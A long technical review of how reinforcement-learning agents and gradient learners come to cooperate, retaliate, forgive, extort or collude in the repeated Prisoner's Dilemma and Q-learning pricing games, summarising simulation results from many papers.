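Each round, Q-learning updates one entry in an agent's table, the estimate for the action the agent just took in the situation it was in. All other entries keep their old values, so the initial values can affect learning for a long time. Some experimenters have agents play a batch of rounds with fixed strategies and then update from the averages. Larger batches give more accurate estimates, and an unlimited batch removes chance from learning.

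The table compares the main simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Learners | Discount factor | Exploration rate | Starting values | Batch size | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players sharing one table | 0.6 | zero, or low and constant | defection preferred, cooperation overrated | 1 round | win-stay, lose-shift |
| Two tables, exact averages | 0.99 | below 0.1 | random | unlimited | win-stay, lose-shift in at most 40–50% of runs |
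| Two tables, large batches | 0.99 | 0.1 | random | 2,048 or 4,096 rounds | win-stay, lose-shift in over 80% of runs |
| Two tables, updates every round | 0.98 | 0.01 | random | 1 round | almost constant cooperation |
| Two tables, very long runs | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.1 to 0.2 | ten different sets | 1 round | always defect or win-stay, lose-shift, depending on payoffs |

### A proven route out of defection

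While a co-player acts at random, an agent's actions don't affect the co-player's next move, so defecting earns the most reward. Learners that begin with heavy exploration therefore tend to learn defection first and must later unlearn it to cooperate.

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that Q-learners can move from mutual defection to cooperation when both players use the same table. Suppose each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The discount factor is 0.6. The players start in mutual defection, with a table that favours defecting in every situation. Without exploration, they keep defecting at first, and only the value of defecting after mutual defection changes. It moves towards 2.5, the discounted total of 1 point a round forever. If the table's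 value for cooperating after mutual defection is higher than 2.5, it eventually exceeds the value of defecting, and both players try cooperating.

Defecting after mutual cooperation still has a higher value in the table than cooperating again, so the players now alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. As they alternate, the value of defecting approaches (1 + 0.6 × 3)/(1 − 0.6²), or 4.375. If the table's value for cooperating again is higher than that, the players eventually stop defecting after mutual cooperation too, and they then play win-stay, lose-shift.

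The proof requires starting values within specific ranges. In this example, the value of cooperating must start between 2.5 and 4.375 after mutual defection, and between 4.375 and 7.5 after mutual cooperation. The value of defecting after mutual defection must also start below the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation. In the paper's simulations, players that started outside the required ranges did not reach win-stay, lose-shift.

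On this route neither player ever defects alone, so the rule for punishing a lone defector stays as it was in the starting table, and the players have not learned that it deters anyone. The route also bypasses grim, because grim has to keep defecting after mutual defection, and the entry for that case is the first to change.

With exploration, the guarantee is weaker. The players reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating strategy with high probability if exploration and the learning rate are low enough. The simulations used a mild dilemma, in which a cooperator gives up a ninth of what the co-player gains. Over 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each combination of settings, low exploration and learning rates usually led to cooperation, but no run led to cooperation when players made the wrong move 20% of the time. A small neural network that had first learned to defect against a random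 player also reached win-stay, lose-shift, after about 6,000 updates, but by a different path. It first learned to cooperate after rounds in which only one player had defected, then in every situation, and finally learned to punish a lone defection.

### How chance helps two separate learners

Two agents with separate tables do not change their policies at the same moment, so the proof does not cover them. Barfuss and Meylahn simulated this case with a method similar to Q-learning. Q-learning values the next situation by the agent's best action there, while their method averages the values of all the agent's possible actions, weighted by their probability, including exploration. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 and mutual defection gave each 0. A lone defector got 1.5 and the cooperator −0.2 in one version of the game, and 1.25 and −0.25 in the other.

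In the first analysis, the agents learned from exact averages, which removed chance. From 250 random starting Q-tables, at best 40–50% of pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift, and only when the learning rate and the exploration rate were both below about 0.1. At higher rates, more than half ended in permanent defection. When agents instead switch straight to the best reply, at most one in 64 of the possible strategy pairs leads to win-stay, lose-shift, whatever the payoffs.

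With batches of a few thousand rounds, the estimates contained sampling error, and cooperation became much more common. The share of pairs using win-stay, lose-shift rose above 80% after about 100,000 rounds, while the shares using always defect and grim rose at first and then fell. Sampling error occasionally makes the wrong action look better, and Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that this is less likely to move pairs away from win-stay, lose-shift than from the other two strategies. An exploration rate of 0.3 kept cooperation low, and a rate of 0.03 made learning slow.

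These runs are better evidence that pairs escape defection than that they prefer forgiveness to grim. By Barfuss and Meylahn's formula, grim is stable at the runs' exploration rate of 0.1 only up to a discount factor of about 0.90 in one version of the game and 0.93 in the other. These runs used 0.99, so no pair could have stayed with grim. The runs with updates every round are a fairer test, because both strategies are stable at their discount factor of 0.98 and exploration rate of 0.01. After about a million rounds, 1,000 pairs with random starting tables were cooperating almost all the time, which grim pairs could not have done.

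*Quantifying the likelihood of learning collusive strategy equilibria* (Meylahn, 2025) also analyzes a different algorithm, Decentralized Q-learning. Each agent holds its strategy fixed for a long phase, estimates its best reply to the other's strategy, and only then considers switching. The paper gives conditions under which some chain of switches leads from every pair of strategies to an equilibrium. Under these conditions, the algorithm settles into an equilibrium, and the map of best replies gives the probability of reaching each one. Meylahn (2024) noted in a talk on this work that only some of the equilibria lead to robust collusion. Grim is an obvious example of one that does not. Counting every equilibrium that can sustain cooperation would therefore overstate how often cooperation survives mistakes.

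### Why grim hardly ever appears

Agents that keep exploring don't settle permanently on one strategy, so Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, measured how much time pairs spend playing each strategy. They tested 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. Runs started with value estimates that were all very high, all very low or random, or at one of the three equilibria. Grim was practically absent throughout, even though some runs started there.

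Meylahn and Schäfer explain the balance between defection and forgiveness starting from the gap between the values of the best and second-best action. An agent changes its behaviour only if chance errors in its estimates close this gap, so a strategy's stability depends on its smallest gap. They predict that win-stay, lose-shift will dominate when its smallest gap is larger than that of always defect.

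In the donation game the rule becomes very simple. The gap for always defect is c in every situation, and win-stay, lose-shift has a larger one if

γ > 2c / [(1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c)].

Win-stay, lose-shift needs exactly twice the discount factor to dominate that it needs to be stable. With b = 3, c = 1 and an exploration rate of 0.1, it is stable above 0.654 but would need a discount factor of 1.31 to dominate, which is impossible. With b = 5, the discount factor needed to dominate drops to 0.635. A forgiving strategy can therefore be stable in a game where learners still spend most of their time defecting.

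The same calculation accounts for the absence of grim. With b = 5, c = 1, an exploration rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.85, all three strategies are stable, but their smallest gaps are very different:

| Strategy | Smallest gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.68 |
| Always defect | 1.00 |
| Grim trigger | 0.23 |

Grim's gap is smallest after mutual defection. Cooperating then loses 1 point but may restart cooperation if the co-player explores. That chance is worth 0.77 points here, which leaves a gap of 0.23. Because the chance is always worth something, grim's smallest gap is below that of always defect at any settings where grim is stable.

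The size of the chance errors can also differ between strategies, so the gaps alone don't fully determine the outcome. The prediction still scored between 0.91 and 0.92 on the measure Meylahn and Schäfer used, where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer earns at most 0.5. It predicted when mutual defection stops dominating (about 0.95) better than when mutual cooperation takes over (0.6 to 0.7). Near the dividing line, pairs spend a good deal of time with one agent cooperating and the other defecting.

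Meylahn and Schäfer tested no discount factor above 0.85, because at that value even 200 million rounds were often too few for pairs with different starting values to end up behaving alike. Run length also matters because agents without memory can cooperate for so long that they seem to have settled, even though their behavior later changes, as Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) show in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*.

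### Price wars between Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues still provide the clearest example of punishment followed by a return to cooperation. After they forced one seller to cut its price, most pairs were back at high prices within five to seven periods. But the sellers' Q-tables are much larger than those for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and critics doubt that the sellers learned the punishment as a deterrent.

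Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, reran the algorithm with a discount factor of 0.95, a learning rate of 0.15 and updates after every period. Each price's starting value was the discounted profit it would earn against a rival choosing at random. The exploration rate began at 1 and shrank by a factor of e every 250,000 periods, reaching 0.018 by the end of a one-million-period run. On an index from 0 (competitive profits) to 1 (monopoly profits), 500 pairs averaged 0.65, and the lowest scored 0.13. With a discount factor of 0.1, the average was 0.20.

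They also looked for grim strategies. A small version of the game with three prices has 101 equilibria. In 27 of them, deviating from a high price leads to a permanent return to the competitive price, so learners could in principle have learned grim. In the full game with 15 prices, the trained pairs did not play grim. In almost every case, most combinations of prices led back to the pair's high-price outcome.

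Among the most collusive pairs, nearly all of these return paths ran through one combination of prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn treat such a bottleneck as a sign of punishment, but not proof, since it may also come from arbitrary responses in situations the sellers rarely met. Every combination of prices leads to exactly one other, so on average only one leads into each. Even responses chosen at random can therefore easily leave a single way back to the resting point.

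Meylahn and Schäfer cite a related objection from Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who argue that fading exploration drives the cooperation and that the apparent punishments may be artefacts of the learning process. The settings make this plausible. A seller's table has 225 situations and 15 prices, or 3,375 entries. Over a run, the seller makes about 245,000 random choices, roughly 73 per entry. Half of them come in the first 170,000 periods, when the rival is also choosing at random more than half the time. Entries that the pair seldom revisits later keep values learned when the rival chose at random much more often.

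*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examines how Q-learning works and finds no immediate reason for alarm about sellers systematically learning to collude. High prices do not require an ability to punish, since Q-learners without memory can also cooperate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), these memoryless learners cooperate over a wide range of payoffs, moving in and out of cooperation at random. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) derives a formula that uses the learning rate and the payoffs to predict whether such learners cooperate or defect.

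The newer work answers part of the criticism. Fading exploration cannot be the only cause of forgiving cooperation, because Meylahn and Schäfer's agents explored at a constant rate. High prices also do not depend on Calvano and colleagues' particular algorithm. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn ran Decentralized Q-learning in a game with five prices, the index rose from about zero at a discount factor of 0.1 to 0.56 at 0.9. Neither result shows that the original sellers learned to use price wars as deterrents. The case for forgiveness is stronger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where researchers can inspect every entry of the table.

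Averages can hide differences between pairs in either game. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, studied sellers that take turns setting prices and found that prices, cycles and degrees of collusion can differ considerably even when the summaries are similar. Researchers have to run a forced-deviation test on each pair separately, because an average index of 0.65 does not describe a typical strategy.

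### From two tables to larger games

A table for the Prisoner's Dilemma has eight entries, and an agent that explores at all will try each of them thousands of times. In a pricing game with 15 prices, adding a third seller raises the number of situations from 225 to 3,375, and giving two sellers a second period of memory instead raises it to 50,625. With three sellers, the same 245,000 random choices would average fewer than five per entry, and most would be made while the rivals were still acting largely at random. Results from small tables are therefore weak evidence of whether agents in Coins or Harvest would explore enough to discover how others respond to a defection.

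Punishment is also simpler with two players. Each knows who defected, and defecting in return hurts only that player. In a group of five, an agent that stops cooperating also hurts the cooperators, who may mistake its punishment for a new defection. A sanction aimed at one agent avoids this, but the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no such action. Two-player simulations cannot show whether a group would learn to forgive one member while continuing to cooperate with the rest.

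In nearly all these simulations, each agent meets only the partner it trained with. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired sellers from separate runs, the index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar drop. Learners that keep changing partners need a strategy that also works with new ones.

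## How forgiveness spreads in simulated populations of learners

When agents keep changing partners, the best strategy for each depends on how many others reciprocate. In October 2026, Wolfe and Plotkin modelled such a population. Their selfish learners ended up either always defecting or forgiving about half of all defections, depending on whether they all learned at the same speed.

The agents play the donation game with reactive strategies, each defined by two probabilities, reciprocity p and forgiveness q. At every learning step, each agent plays an endlessly repeated game against each of the others and finds its average payoff. It then works out the gradient, the direction of change in p and q that would raise this payoff fastest, and takes a small step in that direction, scaled by its learning rate. All agents update at the same time. Both probabilities stay between 0.001 and 0.999,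 so even the strictest agent occasionally makes a mistake.

### When it pays to cooperate more

Suppose an agent cooperates in a share x₁ of rounds. Its co-player cooperates with probability p₂ after a cooperation and q₂ after a defection, and therefore cooperates in a share q₂ + (p₂ − q₂)x₁ of rounds. The agent gains b from each of those rounds and pays c for each of its own cooperative moves, so

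average payoff = bq₂ + [b(p₂ − q₂) − c] x₁.

The agent cannot influence the first term. Because of the second, cooperating more raises the agent's payoff only if the co-player's p − q exceeds c/b, which is the earlier limit on generosity. The difference p − q measures how strongly a player responds to what its partner does, and it is zero for players who always defect or always cooperate. The table uses b = 1 and c = 0.5, the values from Wolfe and Plotkin's main runs.

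| Co-player | p − q | Net gain from one more cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unconditional cooperation | 0 | −0.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | +0.5 |

Raising p and raising q both make an agent cooperate more often, so the gradient against any one co-player either raises both or lowers both. In a population, the agent follows the average gradient over all its co-players, and strong reciprocators count for more in that average if the agent is a strong reciprocator too. When two such players meet, an extra cooperation by one makes later cooperation by both more likely. The gradient formula divides by (1 − r₁r₂)², where r₁ and r₂ are the two players' values of p − q. If both are 0.9, this multiplies the effect by about 28.

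### The collapse of forgiveness

Wolfe and Plotkin compared two populations of 2,500 agents with strategies scattered at random over the square. Every agent in the first population had a learning rate of 0.2, while the rates in the second were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average.

At the start, only about one agent in eight has a p − q above 0.5, so cooperation loses points on average and every agent's gradient points towards less reciprocity and less forgiveness. The fast learners are soon close to always defecting. Once most of the population defects, an agent gains practically nothing by lowering p any further, because p matters only after a co-player has cooperated. Against a population that always defects, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners have hardly changed by this time, so those that began with a high p then lose their forgiveness but keep nearly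 all of their reciprocity.

In both populations, every agent's q falls to the minimum. At that point the populations differ only in how p is distributed. The equal-rate population has a higher average p, but it lacks the very high values that slow learners preserve in the mixed population. The mixed population later recovers, while the equal-rate population ends up always defecting. Stopping the simulation when q reaches its minimum would therefore wrongly suggest that selfish learning destroys forgiveness whatever the learning rates.

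To test whether the spread of p at this point decides the outcome, Wolfe and Plotkin exchanged the two populations' learning rates. The mixed population still recovered when its learners all had the same, sufficiently low rate from then on, and the equal-rate population still ended in defection when its learners had varied rates. Varied rates therefore help during the collapse, by keeping some strong reciprocators in the population.

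There is also a proof, though it covers less than the simulations. If forgiveness stays at its minimum, the whole population moves to tit-for-tat whenever the average of (bs − c)(1 + s) is positive, where s is a co-player's p − q. The average is positive when an always-defecting agent would gain by cooperating more, and if that agent would gain, so would all the others. Each learning step then increases the average. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, a population of only tit-for-tat and always-defect players meets the condition if slightly more than a third play tit-for-tat. A separate condition guarantees that everyone ends up defecting.

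When each population first reached the unforgiving state, it met neither condition. The equal-rate population met the condition for defection by step 1,900, so its outcome from then on is certain. The mixed population became more forgiving before it met the condition for tit-for-tat, and Wolfe and Plotkin show that recovery in simulations but do not prove it.

### The return to generous tit-for-tat

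The agents closest to tit-for-tat recover first. At step 4,500 all the agents in the mixed population were still unforgiving, but many had a high p. These agents began to forgive while others were still always defecting. By step 5,800 every agent had reached the maximum p, and the average q was 0.41.

Forgiveness stops rising near 1 − c/b, which is 0.5 in these runs. At that value p − q equals c/b, so co-players earn the same whatever they do. Two agents with q = 0.5 need two rounds on average to restore cooperation after a slip. Each earns 0.499 points a round, almost as much as the 0.4995 that two unconditional cooperators would get.

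The population did not settle there smoothly. As the average q approached 0.5, several very forgiving agents began to reciprocate less, because the others were now forgiving enough for them to benefit from it. Most of the population responded by lowering q, and nearly all the exploiters returned to full reciprocity. One had still not done so after 25,000 steps, when its p was 0.68. Wolfe and Plotkin then took a sample of 125 agents, sped up their learning a hundredfold and ran ten billion more steps. By the end, this agent was also close to generous tit-for-tat.

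All replies to generous tit-for-tat earn the same payoff, which rules the strategy out for Q-learners and also makes it fragile here. If everyone becomes slightly too forgiving, each agent gains by cooperating less. Defections are so rare that q has little effect on anyone's payoff, so learning mostly lowers p. The agents become less responsive, which increases the gain from defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that, when learning rates are equal and not too high, a population sharing one strategy cannot return to generous tit-for-tat once its p − q has dropped below c/b. In a simulation of 250 agents, raising everyone's q by one millionth started the collapse. A population with varied learning rates also declined after this disturbance but recovered, again because slow learners had kept a high p.

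Larger and more irregular disturbances gave the same contrast. Wolfe and Plotkin did 500 runs with equal rates and 500 with varied rates, each time moving a random share of 250 agents, from 1% to 100%, to random points within 0.01 of generous tit-for-tat. Every agent returned to full reciprocity in every run with varied rates, but none did with equal rates. These runs resemble a forced-deviation test, except that the experimenters changed strategies rather than single moves and left learning on. They show that a population can relearn generosity, which is a much slower process than one agent forgiving another.

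The advantage of varied learning rates also depends on the game. Wolfe and Plotkin ran populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with 25 starting populations for each combination of b/c and spread of learning rates. Cooperation became more common as b/c rose, and more varied populations achieved it at a lower b/c. When b/c was too low, no amount of variation helped. In populations of ten, the outcome varied between starting populations because a few more or fewer agents with a high p could change it. With 1,000 agents, b/c and the spread of learning rates almost completely determined the result.

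### Noise and random encounters

Like varied learning rates, random noise in learning rescues cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin gave all agents the same learning rate and added a small random change to every update, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.05. These populations also became generous, with p near 1 and q near 0.5.

Even with noise, 98.9% of 1,000 pairs that learned only from each other had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240, while the rest cooperated almost fully. These pairs had weaker noise (standard deviation 0.001) than the populations, so the comparison between the two is not exact. By contrast, chance errors helped most pairs to cooperate in Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, but those pairs were learning win-stay, lose-shift, which is not a reactive strategy.

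Chance can also come from whom an agent meets. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 agents with the same learning rate, 0.001. At each step, the agents played in pairs for an average of 10,000 rounds, and both players then took one gradient step against that partner alone. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator 0. The average payoff ended only slightly above 1 when pairs stayed together, but when agents drew new partners at every step, it first fell and then climbed to 3.

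In a version restricted to reactive strategies, McAvoy and colleagues could track the whole distribution of p and q. After 400 steps, most of the population was close to always defect, with some agents near tit-for-tat. By step 3,000, agents were moving away from defection, and by step 10,000 they reciprocated cooperation and forgave some defections, but too few for partners to exploit them. Wolfe and Plotkin later found the same sequence, but in this model it did not require variation in learning rates.

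A likely reason is that the two models handle the lower limits on p and q differently. When an always-defecting agent meets another defector, its gradient points downward, but it is already at the lower limits and doesn't move. When it meets a strong reciprocator, it moves up, so even rare meetings with reciprocators can add up. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents average over all co-players before they move, so a large majority of defectors cancels out the effect of a few reciprocators. The finding that equal learners end in defection thus depends on every agent learning from the whole population at once.

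McAvoy and colleagues also found limits to the benefits of changing partners. Subpopulations with slightly more than two members did not reliably reach the best payoff. In a game where partners do best by making opposite choices, stable pairs coordinated well but a mixing population did not, because agents who keep meeting strangers have trouble settling who makes which choice.

### Imitation and choice among whole strategies

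In the early 1990s, biologists found the same path from defection to generosity in populations that did not learn by gradients. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 simulation, which started with 100 randomly chosen reactive strategies, all equally common. Strategies that earned more then became more common, as if their users had more offspring or more imitators. Always defect usually took over. Occasionally, tit-for-tat spread among the defectors and then gave way to generous tit-for-tat, which defectors could not invade. Tit-for-tat has the same role among gradient learners, but there the reciprocators influence other agents by changing which behavior earns the most, not by being copied.

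Later work qualified the 1992 result. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) proves it for a simplified population with three strategies: always defect, something very close to tit-for-tat, and a generous strategy. Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014), in *Reactive Strategies*, found that generous tit-for-tat wins only when there are not too many strategies available, and that defection wins otherwise. The outcome also depended on which version of the growth equation they used. These findings are a weaker objection to Wolfe and Plotkin's model, because its agents can move anywhere on the square. An infinite-population version of that model, with 2,500 grid points for each learning rate, gave the same two outcomes.

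Generosity is also less durable in populations that learn by imitation. In 2010, Lorens Imhof and Nowak added mutation to the 1992 set-up, and their populations cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection. In the imitation model of *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, populations spent most of their time either near always defect or at a high probability p of returning cooperation, with moderate forgiveness, and neither state was stable. When everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators can do as well as the rest and spread by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient learners avoid the cycle because the rest of the population becomes less forgiving as soon as a few agents start to exploit it.

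Geng and colleagues combined features of both approaches. Their agents learn by reinforcement, but each chooses among 100 complete reactive strategies, four close to the corners of the square and 96 drawn at random. An agent holds a probability for each strategy and raises it for those that earn more against the current population. With b = 5 and c = 1, agents that started with random choices favoured always defect at first, then tit-for-tat, then a generous strategy with p = 0.99 and q = 0.24.

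The population then cycled between the generous strategy, unconditional cooperation and anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the co-player's last move. Wolfe and Plotkin's payoff formula explains the first turn of the cycle. In a population of generous players, each earns 3.84 points a round, but an unconditional cooperator earns 3.92 because it does not answer accidental defections with more defection. Unconditional cooperation therefore spreads, and anti-tit-for-tat can exploit it. Cooperation remained close to 100% throughout, so the cooperation rate alone would not show that the agents repeatedly gave up reciprocity.

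The generous strategy in this simulation also forgave much less than the theoretical maximum, 1 − c/b. With these payoffs, that maximum is 0.8, more than three times the q that Geng and colleagues' agents favoured. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, by contrast, agents learn to forgive at the maximum rate.

### No room for a lasting grudge

Forgiveness did not have to compete with grim trigger in any of the reactive models. A reactive agent remembers only its co-player's last move, so the least forgiving reciprocator available is tit-for-tat. The models also exclude win-stay, lose-shift, and adding it can change which strategy wins. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reports evolutionary simulations with a wider range of strategies, in which win-stay, lose-shift was unexpectedly successful.

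Agents in McAvoy and colleagues' main simulations respond to both players' last moves, so they can play the one-round version of grim. They earned an average payoff of 3, but grim players would earn that too, because these agents can cooperate without ever defecting by mistake. The evidence that the learners became forgiving, and not merely cooperative, comes from the reactive version of the simulations.

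The agents also have far more information than a reinforcement learning agent would, because computing an exact gradient requires the payoffs and the values of p and q of everyone they play. McAvoy and colleagues relaxed this requirement by letting agents try a nearby strategy on the current partner and keep it if it earned more, and the population still did very well. Wolfe and Plotkin leave open what would happen if their agents learned from a sample of co-players, but their results with noise suggest that some inaccuracy could even help.

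A harder requirement is that strong reciprocators exist before learning begins, since varied learning rates can preserve them but not create them. McAvoy and colleagues point out that a population in which everyone starts by always defecting would never stop defecting, however often partners change. Neural networks usually start by acting almost at random whatever the co-player has done, so every agent's p − q is close to zero, and mixing such agents may do little to increase cooperation. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 neural Q-learners with randomly assigned partners, and most of the densely connected populations ended in mutual defection.

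## Training experiments that vary the co-players

Neural networks that learn only from others like themselves usually end up defecting against each other, because none of them starts out rewarding cooperation. Experimenters can add variety by choosing each network's training partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents played half their games against randomly drawn strategies and learned to cooperate, although each was maximising only its own reward. Other experimenters have added short-sighted learners, hidden how much partners care about each other, or let agents choose their partners. Nearly all of this work measures how often agents cooperate, and hardly any of it tests what they do after a defection has ended.

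### A pool of random partners

Weis and colleagues' agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in games of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 point and mutual defection gave 0, while a lone defector got 2 and its partner lost 1. This is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each agent was a small recurrent network, which keeps a summary of all earlier rounds in its memory. It played half of its games against another learning network and half against a memory-one strategy with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

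On average across ten random seeds, the agents came to cooperate with each other under two learning algorithms. One was A2C, a standard actor–critic method. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict how a game will continue, uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds, and shifts the agent towards moves that lead to more reward.

Two changes to the set-up each brought back mutual defection. In the first, the experimenters removed the random strategies, so agents trained only against another learner. For the predictive learner, they also changed the games used to pretrain it, so removing the random strategies may not be the only cause of its defection. In the second, they kept the random strategies but told each agent at the start whom it faced, giving it either the random partner's exact probabilities or a signal that the partner was a learner.

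Training against the random partners teaches an agent to work out its partner's strategy from the moves and adapt during the game. An agent that knows its partner's strategy from the start has no need to do this. The random partners do not teach cooperation by rewarding it, since in the long run a constant cooperator earns more than a constant defector against only about 7% of them.

Son and colleagues also found that identity information can reduce cooperation, in experiments where 32 agents chose their partners. When agents saw only a partner's last move, adding the partner's identity number kept mutual cooperation below 30% of interactions. When they saw the partner's last five or ten moves, cooperation rose above 50% and identity no longer made a statistically clear difference. Son and colleagues' explanation is that a defector only has to learn to exploit the partner it picks, whereas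 a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against many different agents. Cooperation still collapsed among Weis and colleagues' agents, which could draw on the whole game, but those agents had much more information about their co-players than an identity number.

The cooperation in the mixed pool could be forgiving or grim. With b only twice c, grim can be stable but win-stay, lose-shift cannot. The forgiving All-or-None strategy can also be stable, and recurrent networks have enough memory to play it. If two grim agents each defected by chance in 1% of rounds, they would both cooperate in only about 43 of 100 rounds, so near-complete cooperation would suggest forgiveness. But this inference fails if training has removed almost all randomness from the agents' moves.

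### How extortion could lead to cooperation

Weis and colleagues attribute their result to extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter holds its gain over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple of its partner's gain, such as several times as much. With the payoffs above, the following strategy earns three times what its partner earns. The first letter is the extorter's own last move.

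| | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the extorter cooperates** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Against a partner that always cooperates, this extorter cooperates in five out of seven rounds. It averages 1.29 points a round and the partner 0.43. The partner is exploited but still does better than under mutual defection, where it would get nothing. A partner that learns from its rewards will therefore learn to cooperate.

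To test the explanation, Weis and colleagues first trained a network only against random strategies. Its weights stayed fixed during a game, yet it identified what kind of partner it had and moved towards the best reply, an ability known as in-context learning. They then froze this network and trained a new agent against it, which learned to push the network into one-sided cooperation. With A2C, the exploiter scored about 1.25 points, more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation, although its irregular play suggested a trick that worked against that particular network rather than ordinary extortion. The predictive learner's exploiter scored about 0.9 points, still more than its opponent.

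In the final experiment, two exploiters trained against each other. Each still adapted during a game, so pressure from the other made it cooperate more. That cooperation earned more reward, and further training reinforced it. Pairs of predictive learners went on to cooperate. Pairs of A2C learners moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they fell back into mutual defection.

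In the mixed pool, these effects occur together. The random strategies keep agents adaptable, which makes them open to extortion, and two agents that try to extort each other both learn to cooperate. Early in training, agents opened their games by trying to extort their partner, and cooperation between learners then rose.

Extortion also gives some reason to expect forgiveness. Two players using the extortion strategy in the table end up defecting forever, because neither cooperates after mutual defection. Since each player's payoff is tied to the other's, either could earn more by occasionally cooperating after mutual defection. Mutual extortion should push learners away from grim reciprocity, at least if their strategies resemble the textbook version. A forced-deviation test on the trained pairs would show whether this happens.

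### Partners that are still learning

The idea of shaping a partner's learning goes back to LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary learner treats its partner's policy as fixed. A LOLA agent instead works out what it would earn after the partner's next learning step:

J₁(φ₁, φ₂ + α ∂J₂/∂φ₂)

J₁ and J₂ are the two agents' expected rewards, φ₁ and φ₂ are the numbers that define their policies, and α is the size of the partner's learning step. The agent adjusts φ₁ to raise this quantity, so it can gain by making it more rewarding for its partner to learn to cooperate.

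In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) investigated why this leads to cooperation. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few learning steps ahead, but their rewards dropped when they looked further. The rewards alone could not show whether the agents were defecting unconditionally or trying to extort each other, so the researchers froze a policy trained to look 20 steps ahead and trained an ordinary learner against it. The policy extorted the learner, which showed that the low rewards came from two extorters facing each other.

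Meulemans and colleagues argue that cooperation needs two opposing pressures. Ordinary learners can be shaped, so they make extortion profitable and move an agent away from constant defection. Other learning-aware agents don't give in as quickly, which makes extortion less profitable than cooperation. LOLA provides both pressures when it looks only a few steps ahead, because it then simulates its partner as a learner that still resembles the real one.

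They confirmed this with memory-one agents whose rewards they could calculate exactly. Learning-aware agents extorted ordinary learners when those were their only co-players. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative. Groups containing both kinds of agent also learned to cooperate, even when they started out always defecting, but groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. Differences among the learners helped, as varied learning rates did in Wolfe and Plotkin's populations.

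LOLA needs access to its partner's parameters. Weis and colleagues group Advantage Alignment, a 2024 algorithm by Juan Duque and colleagues, with LOLA among methods that explicitly model the partner's learning step. Meulemans and colleagues' method avoids modeling that step by letting an agent observe a long series of games during which its ordinary partners update their policies. The partners learn from whole batches of games, so any single move has a tiny effect on what they learn. The method therefore credits each move with the later rewards across the entire batch and adds up the small effects. Recurrent networks trained this way cooperated with each other and extorted ordinary learners, without being told which was which. The same networks defected when the researchers used an older rule that gives too much weight to the current game.

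With ordinary learners, the trained agents cooperated in the early games of a series to keep their partners cooperating, then exploited them towards the end. An observer who saw only the early games would have mistaken the agents for steady cooperators.

The researchers also tested the method in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup they adapted from Melting Pot, a suite of environments for testing groups of agents. Each agent can temporarily freeze the other by zapping it. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group earned more than agents trained with earlier methods, shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less. Ordinary learners did more of the cleaning when they played against learning-aware agents, but they also earned more than when they played against agents trained with earlier methods.

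None of this establishes that zapping was a punishment. If it was, an agent would be zapped more often after it stopped cleaning, and if the other agents were forgiving, they would stop zapping it once it resumed. Infrequent zapping is consistent with forgiving agents, but also with agents that avoid provoking severe punishment and agents that have no use for zapping. Preventing one agent from cleaning for a hundred steps and then letting it clean again would help distinguish these cases.

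### Partners with hidden motives

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) varied the partners' rewards in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 2, mutual defection gave each 0, and a lone defector received 4 while its partner lost 2. The game had a 0.1 probability of ending after each round. In some training games each agent received only its own reward, and in others it received a randomly weighted average of its own reward and its partner's.

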